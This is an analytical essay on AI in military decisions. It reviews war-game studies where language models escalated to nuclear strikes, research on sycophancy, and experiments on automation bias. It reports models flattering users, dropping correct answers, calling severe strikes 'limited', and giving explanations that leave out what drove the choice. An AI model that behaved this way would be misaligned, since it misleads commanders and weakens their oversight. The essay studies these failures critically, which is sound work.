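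Full strategic nuclear war happened three times in Payne's war games, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so by the fourth turn of the scenario in which each side believes the other is about to strike first. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a set of tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned each into full strategic nuclear war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose this outcome, but he states plainly in the main text that it did not.

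No model picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models than escalation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discourage concessions. A state that concedes while its opponent advances loses territory, and if it loses enough, it loses the game. The victory conditions don't penalise the winner for the people it has killed. Human players might also have refused to concede under those rules, but Payne did not run the game with people.

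When models used nuclear threats and strikes against each other, they usually failed to make the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at 450 or above. A general should know this if software recommends a nuclear threat to end a crisis.

How far the game escalated depended heavily on the model. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude and Gemini started from the same briefing but escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns.

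### What a deadline changed

In the nine games with no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of its six appearances and lost all four games against other models. In the twelve games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 every time and won six of its eight games against other models. Its median highest action rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900.

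In one of these games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns while its opponent gained ground. On turn 19 of 20, it ordered several nuclear strikes, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned them into a strategic attack.

Claude's highest actions had a median of about 850 with or without a deadline, but its results got worse with one. It won all six open-ended games against other models and only two of six with a deadline. In one of the losses, it was close to victory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness.

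Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. The deadline scenarios were also more frightening. In one, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may be following the briefing. However, GPT-5.2 also reached 450 or more in the race for minerals, where the briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons and the loser faces only economic and technological decline. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

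Unlike an officer facing a deadline, the models had as much time to compute on the last turn as on the first. The deadline appeared only in the prompt. If a deadline in the text is enough to change the output, then staff who type "four minutes to launch window" into a decision-support system might change its recommendation.

### Older and newer simulations

Concern about escalation by language models grew after two studies in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play eight countries over 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none had de-escalated by the end. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the worst. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, in a simulated crisis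 between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Several generations of models have appeared since.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2. They reused four exercises that student groups had played at American universities. Three were about international tensions over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire. The models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions.

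The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, but the students also escalated moderately, so the rise alone does not show that the models were unusually aggressive.

Another language model classified the models' explanations, and people checked a sample. The explanations mostly emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and contained little reasoning about how to beat an adversary. Mild language is therefore a poor guide to how severe an action is. GPT-5.2, for example, described its nuclear strikes as limited. A general with four minutes to decide may still read the explanation more closely than the action.

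Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tested framing more directly. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its original level, at least in English. The games show that framing still strongly affects models newer than those of 2024, though they were not about nuclear weapons.

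### Reducing escalation with a prompt

If framing can make a model more aggressive, it should also be able to make one less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users without technical training could do this. They ran Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and so should be hard to restrain. Each action received a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

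They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 at the standard setting of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5, and to 3.33 when they removed almost all the randomness.

The researchers then returned to the standard temperature setting and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by 8 per cent. Asking the model to write private notes on how to pursue its goals without provoking unwanted reactions lowered it by 28 per cent. Asking for private notes on de-escalation strategies lowered it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Nuclear actions had already been rare, with about six across ten games of eight countries each.

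Elbaum and Panter's results do not support their broad conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. They tested one model from one peaceful starting point, and the crisis still intensified over the 14 days under every version they tracked. More importantly, the score measures how forceful the actions were, not whether they were justified, so a country that surrendered to every demand would score very well. They acknowledge that the game does not measure whether countries achieved their other objectives. A prompt that halves escalation might do so partly by causing wrongful halts.

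A staff officer who asks for "decisive options" may push the output toward escalation without noticing. Anyone who relies on a prompt for restraint has to make sure that nobody edits it and that no later instruction outweighs it.

### From playing a leader to advising one

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told models that they led a nuclear-armed state and that their advisers had presented a plan for a military intervention. The models then scored their willingness to go ahead from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied seven facts in the briefing, such as the likely number of deaths, and ran every combination 100 times in each of five scenarios.

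GPT-4o-mini gave an average score of about 35, and went above 50 in about a fifth of its answers. Strong public support at home raised its score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Expected deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by much less, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect. Public support and the chance of victory also mattered most for nearly all the other models, but their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old. If newer ones respond in the same way, a planner who overstates the chance of success will get a more favourable answer from both the model and the general.

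Even in this experiment, the model was playing a leader. Someone asking a model for advice would give it a different role, and the role affects what it writes. Payne's prompt described one of his two leaders as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. The same model might write quite differently as a careful legal adviser.

An adviser also has choices that these games leave out. At the depot, the best advice may be to send another drone to identify the vehicles, but none of the 30 rungs on Payne's ladder includes that option. An adviser can also say that the evidence is too thin, or offer three options without recommending one. The general can then ask questions, which will steer the next answer, whereas no human interrupts a game between two models.

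The games show that safety training does not reliably stop a model from recommending a nuclear strike and giving fluent reasons for it. They also show that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have thought it almost too passive. Because models differ so much, replacing one with another could change the advice a headquarters receives even if its procedures stay the same. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic may have changed the advice Maven's users receive, although outsiders cannot check.

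To test advice instead, researchers could write several hundred strike packages, put a mistake in some of them, and ask each model to comment as a staff officer would. They would count how often the model objected to the mistaken packages and to the sound ones. They could also check whether it noticed the analyst's remark about water tankers, and whether adding a deadline or a general's opinion made it stop mentioning that remark.

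### A machine that objects on request

Some officers want an AI designed to dissent. In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth propose a "Chief Skeptic" for military planners. They worry that an obliging assistant would reinforce a commander's existing beliefs.

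Their sceptic would use analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer described in a book for CIA analysts. The analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them, instead of looking for support for one. At the depot, the explanations might be launchers, water tankers and decoys. The length of the vehicles fits all three, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Hoses hanging from the sides would fit tankers much better than launchers. A language model could draw up a table of these comparisons in seconds, and the table might show the general that most of her evidence does not distinguish between the possibilities.

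The sceptic would also reject vague phrases such as "it's likely" and demand probabilities. This would help less in the depot case, where the software has already given a figure of 87 per cent and the general needs to know whether to trust it. If the figure is reliable, about 87 of every hundred sets of vehicles that the system rated at 87 per cent in the past should have turned out to be launchers. A sceptic without access to those records could ask for a probability but could not check whether it was reliable.

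Woolley and McConnell argue for the idea but have not tested it. They say such a system would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but they chose that example knowing how it turned out, as did the former red-team member who cited Afghanistan and Syria.

A little experimental evidence comes from a study by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024), in which groups of people made decisions with the help of an AI recommendation while a language model played devil's advocate. In some groups the model argued against the recommendation, and in others against the majority's opinion. The study found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups follow good advice and reject bad advice. The participants were not military officers, and no lives depended on their decisions.

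If a program objects to every order, its objections don't help anyone tell which orders are mistaken. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders are mistaken, and an ordinary adviser objects to 60 of those and to 90 of the 900 sound ones. When this adviser objects, the chance that the order is mistaken rises from 10 per cent to 40 per cent (60 of 150). If a program objects to all 1,000 because somebody told it to, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Giving such a program a vote under a halting rule would be pointless, because either it would stop every order or people would learn to overrule it.

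The sceptic's reasons can still be valuable. It might find the 2019 entry in a disconnected database, or point out that nobody has struck beyond twenty kilometres for two weeks. People may dismiss assigned dissent more readily than genuine dissent, but the general can check facts like these for herself, whether or not the sceptic is sincere.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

Without an instruction to object, language models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They were less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer, and they often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely asked whether they were sure.

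Training is a likely cause of models' tendency to agree with users. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views. Sometimes they even preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and said that it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Later models may be less prone to this, so the 2023 error rates are not a reliable guide to how they behave.

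Suppose the general types, "These look like launchers to me. Do you agree?" If the model says yes because of how she asked, the headquarters will record two judgements when it has only one. A junior officer might agree with her for similar reasons, but her colleagues would recognise that danger, whereas a model's answer can look like a separate check even when it only repeats her view.

Telling the model to be sceptical does not fully solve this. A model that objects as instructed may still give way when the commander replies that she has considered the point and disagrees. A commander who wants the model's own assessment would do better to get it before anyone tells the model what she thinks, in a separate session without her earlier messages.

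### Would several models catch more mistakes?

A headquarters could ask several models the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. Kohli's panel of nine models suggests that the gain would be small. The models came from seven families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only about 2.18 independent votes.

The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On another set, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

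Disagreement among the nine still helped predict mistakes. They all gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and about 9 per cent of those answers were wrong. On the 681 questions where they split, the majority was wrong about 37 per cent of the time. Having a person review all 681 would have caught roughly 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. The other 29 would have gone through unreviewed with what looked like very strong support, because all nine agreed.

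Hossain and colleagues had five small models pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Each model judged every pair under two different sets of instructions, making a panel of ten judges, which the researchers estimated was worth about 3.51 independent votes. That figure is higher than Kohli's, but it does not show that this panel was better, because the tasks differed and these small models were often wrong. Judges' errors were no more alike when they shared a set of instructions than when they did not, so changing the instructions seems a poor way to get a second opinion.

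More advanced models were more accurate but shared more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On one set of questions, each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. Their three votes were therefore equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes, and a majority vote among them was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Using models from different companies did not help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those between Google's Gemini models.

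A panel like this could still be useful if a single objection stopped an order. Suppose each of three models misses 8 per cent of mistaken orders and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. By the beta-binomial calculation used earlier for the three officers, all three would miss the same mistaken order in about 3.5 per cent of cases. That is less than half of one model's rate, but about seventy times the 0.05 per cent expected if the models' errors were independent.

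Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six advanced ones, which brought in more independent evidence and raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. The small models made different mistakes from the advanced ones, but they also made many more. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three advanced models from different companies.

None of these figures should be applied directly to advice in a crisis. The questions were short and had agreed answers, and no enemy had arranged the evidence to mislead the judges. In a headquarters, a shared wrong label or deliberate deception could raise the correlation.

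Payne's three models behaved very differently from one another in the simulated crises, but a difference in how readily models escalate does not make their mistakes independent. If one model recommends force in almost every case and another almost always recommends restraint, they will differ on sound orders as often as on mistaken ones. Both may also treat the eleven vehicles as launchers and differ only on whether to bomb them.

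## When operators defer to machine advice and when they reject it

The general in the depot case can refuse to order the strike whatever the model recommends. Her veto is useful only if she tends to refuse when the model is wrong. It prevents nothing if she follows bad advice, and she causes a wrongful halt if she rejects good advice to strike.

Psychologists have studied two mistakes people make with machine advice. Following bad advice can be a sign of automation bias, while rejecting good advice can be a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, even when it deserves trust.

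### Why less bias does not mean more aversion

Officers can over-trust a machine in two ways. They make an error of commission when they act on bad advice, for example by bombing water tankers that the software labelled as launchers. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because no alert appeared. Stein (2026) warns in the presentation *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that a safety reviewer may take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may just be unable to detect the problem. Some US Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the school strike in Minab, which would be this kind of mistake.

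Bias means accepting wrong recommendations and aversion means rejecting right ones, so an operator can have a low rate of both. Suppose software gives a general 100 recommendations to strike, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She makes 20 errors of bias if she approves them all and 80 errors of aversion if she refuses them all, but she makes neither error if she can tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

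An officer can be prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion if she defers to a machine when she is tired and overrules it whenever she has a hunch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that strong automation bias necessarily means little algorithm aversion, which is true of someone who trusts a machine in every case but not of this officer.

Following bad advice isn't always bias, either. If the software judges 87 per cent of such vehicles correctly, and the general would judge 60 per cent correctly from the same footage, she will usually do better by following it, though she will still approve some mistaken strikes. To call those mistakes automation bias, a researcher has to show that the general gave too little weight to evidence she had against the recommendation.

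### A false alarm after four good forecasts

One experiment came close to meeting that standard. Tao Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people judged possible warnings of a nuclear attack. Burga wrote the thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile from the AI policy think tank IAPS, and shared the manuscript online without publishing it in a journal.

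Participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, some reassuring and some alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

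One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Burga had manipulated the assessments. For one of these groups, they roughly matched what happened in all four crises. For the other, one assessment was far too high for a plainly low-risk crisis.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people who had seen only good assessments, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail.

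With 113 people in three groups, these percentages fit counts of 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. Because the groups are small, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval around 11 of 35 is wide, from about 19 to 48 per cent. Reliable advice probably made people more willing to launch, but the threefold increase is only a rough estimate. Most of the group that trusted the AI, about 24 of the 35, still refused.

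The participants who launched may have believed the AI's estimate of a 67 per cent chance of attack. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once they put the chance at about 61 per cent, so anyone who accepted the AI's figure would have been just above that threshold.

Burga acknowledges that the experiment had no group with a human adviser. If a trusted intelligence officer had given the same warning after four good forecasts, participants might have followed it just as readily. The result would then show too much trust in advice, whatever its source. The participants were also unlike presidential advisers, since 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise and only 9 per cent had a military affiliation.

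Burga gave the same test to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After four good assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the result is a reason for caution when one model reviews another's recommendation, and Burga suggests hiding each model's output from the others.

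### What people learn from seeing a failure

Burga recommends that operators train with simulated failures, because participants who had seen one bad assessment seemed less likely to be misled by another. Similarly, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, Stanislav Petrov overrode his console because he understood the warning system and knew it could fail.

But participants who had seen a failure may have learned to check the AI's assessment against the indicators, or they may simply have started ignoring the AI. The fifth crisis can't distinguish between these because ignoring the AI was the right choice. A better test would add a crisis in which the indicators are ambiguous and the AI's warning is correct. Only participants who had learned to check would still follow the warning fairly often.

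Training that exposes officers to a system's failures could replace their bias toward its advice with an aversion to it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which people distrusted a system after it failed, even though it was normally very reliable. If the software later warned correctly that a target was a water tanker, an officer who had learned to ignore it would miss a good reason to stop.

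The practice failure also closely resembled the test, since both were false alarms in a crisis with mild indicators. Officers who train only on false alarms might not notice when a system misses a real attack, or when it gives a convoy a plausible but wrong label.

The protection may not last. Burga's participants met the fifth crisis shortly after the failure, whereas a real crew might work for years without seeing a failure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software will make fewer mistakes, but operators may catch a smaller share of them. To keep its officers alert, an army would have to keep including bad advice in exercises, along with good advice that looks suspicious, so that officers who rejected all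 advice would also make errors.

Nobody knows whether automation bias would be stronger in a real nuclear crisis. Burga notes that stress, a far more complicated situation and years of good advice from the machine could increase it. But people might concentrate much harder when millions of lives were at stake, and senior officials may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

### When people answer before they see the advice

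Horowitz and Kahn used a simpler task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, about a thousand from each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults. Participants looked at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and had to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

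Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then saw ten aircraft whose identifying features were partly or wholly hidden. They had seven or ten seconds for each. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation, which they could accept or ignore. It came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

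People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser had been extensively tested, they switched most often for a human, but when it was still being tested, they switched more often for an AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people might prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a half-trained analyst, whom they expect to make human errors.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

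*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, predicts that automation bias will become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. If the curve is right, that holds only for people who already know a fair amount, and a short introductory course might make a complete beginner trust AI more. However, the curve is shallow, and it comes from comparing different people rather than following the same officers as they learned.

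Switching could also be reasonable. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing between two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and has good reason to take it from an adviser that had supposedly been extensively tested. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

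Whether people switched answers in the right cases is a better sign of good judgement. Among participants who had done badly during practice, some switches corrected a wrong answer and others replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Corrections made up only about half of these switches for participants with little AI background, but nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

### Are cadets better at resisting bad advice?

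In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited all 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier international survey, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of those trials (20 of 516), compared with 9 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). These totals include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the researchers estimated the chance of following it at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background,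 attitudes to AI, age and sex.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). They hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, however the adviser was described. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and relying on such a claim in a headquarters would help them only if it were true.

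The evidence on aversion is harder to interpret. The researchers expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than the public, but the rates were almost identical, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

Those percentages probably overstate aversion. According to the paper, they cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, the AI should have contradicted the cadets in about half of their easier trials with AI advice, or roughly 260. The table counts 516, nearly all of them. If it includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, many cadets recorded as rejecting good advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to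 change. The count of people who switched to a wrong answer does not have this problem.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They were mostly men, had passed a demanding selection process, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent right when practising, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, so skill at the task is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Randomly assigning cadets to different courses before the test would show much more clearly whether training works.

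### The same intelligence from a person or a machine

Researchers can test whether officers distrust a recommendation because a machine made it by comparing their reactions to AI and human sources. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, reports two experiments that did this with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that militaries use for targeting.

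The University of Haifa's project page for *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* described two possible outcomes before the results were in. Personnel might defer more to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or rely more on human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would answer for its errors.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

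This is the clearest evidence of algorithm aversion in the four experiments, because it measures how people respond to the source of the advice. But it doesn't show that participants were sceptical enough. They may have approved too many of the strikes that each source recommended, trusting the machine too much and the human analysts even more.

The experiments also concerned decisions to approve strikes. When a machine recommends force, aversion to its advice makes a strike less likely. If the software instead warned the general that the vehicles were probably tankers, the same aversion could lead her to bomb them. These results don't show whether officers are as averse to a machine that recommends restraint, which designers of an artificial sceptic would need to know.

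According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. A reader's summary in the comments says the second experiment showed participants three pieces of the source data behind each recommendation. The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, so an officer's decision may depend on much more than trust in software.

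Making people more willing to accept AI advice helps only if the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to check the output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Similarly, in the conformity experiment described earlier, people followed an AI's moral judgements more often when it gave reasons.

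An explanation may also leave out what produced the recommendation. In Burga's test, GPT-3.5 chose to launch nine times after seeing the false assessment, and five of its explanations omitted the assessment and attributed the choice to how dangerous the indicators themselves looked. Evidence the general could check, such as a frame from the drone footage showing the vehicles' hoses, would help her more than a fluent paragraph on why they must be launchers.

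### What officers say and what they do

In a study published in 2025, the political scientist Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at US war colleges, which train people for senior command, about what would make them trust AI in strategic deliberations. He used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying several features of a hypothetical system to find out which ones changed the officers' trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

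War college officers are much closer to strategic decisions than cadets or members of the public. But they were judging hypothetical systems, and an officer who prefers close oversight in a survey may still approve recommendations quickly when more are waiting.

The aircraft experiments give mixed evidence on whether attitudes to AI predict behaviour. In the nine-country study, people who trusted AI more were generally more likely to switch after AI advice. In the West Point comparison, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whether someone followed wrong advice. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers, so a single question about trust would not have captured both differences.

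Simulations can show what people do, although they leave out real danger. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran simulated battlefield scenarios in which participants had to decide whether to shoot. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, participants did this with or without "vision AI", software that detects, tracks and labels things on a screen, and the findings suggested that people may not always take the AI's information into account. Someone who ignores a label because they are watching the target isn't necessarily averse to machines, but a label can't prevent a mistake if it is ignored for any reason.

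### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | When advice appeared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burga | 113 people, mostly non-experts | AI advice or none | With the evidence | More launches after reliable AI advice |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | AI or human adviser | After a first answer | Switching highest with moderate AI background |
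| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | AI or human adviser | After a first answer | Cadets followed less wrong AI advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | AI or human analysts | With the strike decision | Fewer approvals for AI intelligence |

The nuclear experiment and the Israeli one conflict less than they seem to, because Burga compared AI advice with no advice, while the Israeli researchers compared it with human advice. People could easily follow a machine too often and follow a human colleague even more often. Adding a human adviser to Burga's experiment, and a group with no adviser to the Israeli one, would show whether they did.

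Shereshevsky attributes aversion to people's frequent reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. This fits the Israeli finding that aversion grew with the expected harm to civilians, but not Burga's result, where many people deferred although the imagined stakes were the highest possible. Perhaps they deferred because both choices looked dangerous in the nuclear crisis, where waiting might mean losing a city. Refusing to bomb a building usually looks safer than bombing it, and Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who is unsure about the machine may therefore choose whichever option seems easier to defend afterwards.

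Experience with the adviser probably matters too. Burga's participants saw the AI do well four times before it misled them. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers only described how much testing the adviser had undergone. Military personnel also come to an experiment with opinions about real systems and whatever they have heard about those systems' failures.

The timing of the advice could also explain part of the difference. In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer and then received a reminder of it before they could change it. Burga's participants saw the AI's conclusion alongside the evidence, so it could influence how they interpreted each indicator. Stein warns that seeing AI output before forming a judgement gradually changes how reviewers work, in a way they find hard to notice. But none of the four experiments varied the order, so its effect here is a guess.

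These findings support different predictions about the depot. The general sees the recommendation together with the evidence, and the software has probably been right many times before, as it had for Burga's trusting group. But she also sees an estimate of civilian deaths, and such an estimate seems to have made the Israeli participants more suspicious of AI. To learn how its generals would react, an army would have to test them on its own system.

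### An airliner that a crew took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues use the disaster to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as harmful as trusting it too much. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

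According to the US Navy's investigation, Aegis had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but it did not identify the aircraft to the crew as an airliner. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and might be an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

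The crew acted against correct data from the system, but there is little sign that distrust of machines was the reason. The investigators thought that an operator may have picked up the signal of a military aircraft still at the airport and linked it to the airliner. Other crew members seem to have misread or misreported the airliner's altitude. Under the stricter definition of algorithm aversion, someone has to reject information because it came from a machine. Vincennes therefore fits only a broader definition that covers every failure to use correct information from a machine.

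The distinction affects what might have prevented the disaster. Telling the crew to trust Aegis would not have helped someone who believed the system showed a descending aircraft. A clearer display might have helped a great deal, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude and the captain depended on what people told him.

One officer aboard Vincennes did warn that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning, but the officer had no power to stop the launch. The system's data supported the warning and gave the best reason for restraint, but nobody connected the data with the warning in time. This case differs from the usual picture, in which a human restrains an overconfident machine.

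### Twenty seconds for each target

Israel's Lavender system is the most common real-world example of automation bias in targeting. Israeli forces have used it in Gaza to search large databases for suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader comment under Schneier's post, states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. It adds that many operators reportedly came to trust the system so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

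Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence human commanders had chosen to accept before a strike.

Official descriptions of the process don't settle the disagreement. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE explains that only a commander in the Israeli forces can make the final decision to use force, but a commander can make that decision in twenty seconds. Mimran, a specialist in military technology and law, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations where experts weighed the intelligence, risks, military value and legality of a target that a system had found. He was discussing Gospel, a different Israeli system, so his account doesn't show how officers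 reviewed names from Lavender.

Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it doesn't prove automation bias. An officer who approves a name that quickly may trust the software too much, or may be following an order to accept any name above a certain score. Responsible Statecraft repeats a claim that officers had permission to kill up to twenty civilians for each junior Hamas member the system flagged. That kind of permission comes from senior commanders, so training operators to be more sceptical would not change it.

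Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 26 eight-hour shifts. Thirty officers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in the same number of shifts. If the reports are true, the short reviews resulted at least partly from a decision about staffing and pace, since an army at war can usually find thirty officers for a task it considers important.

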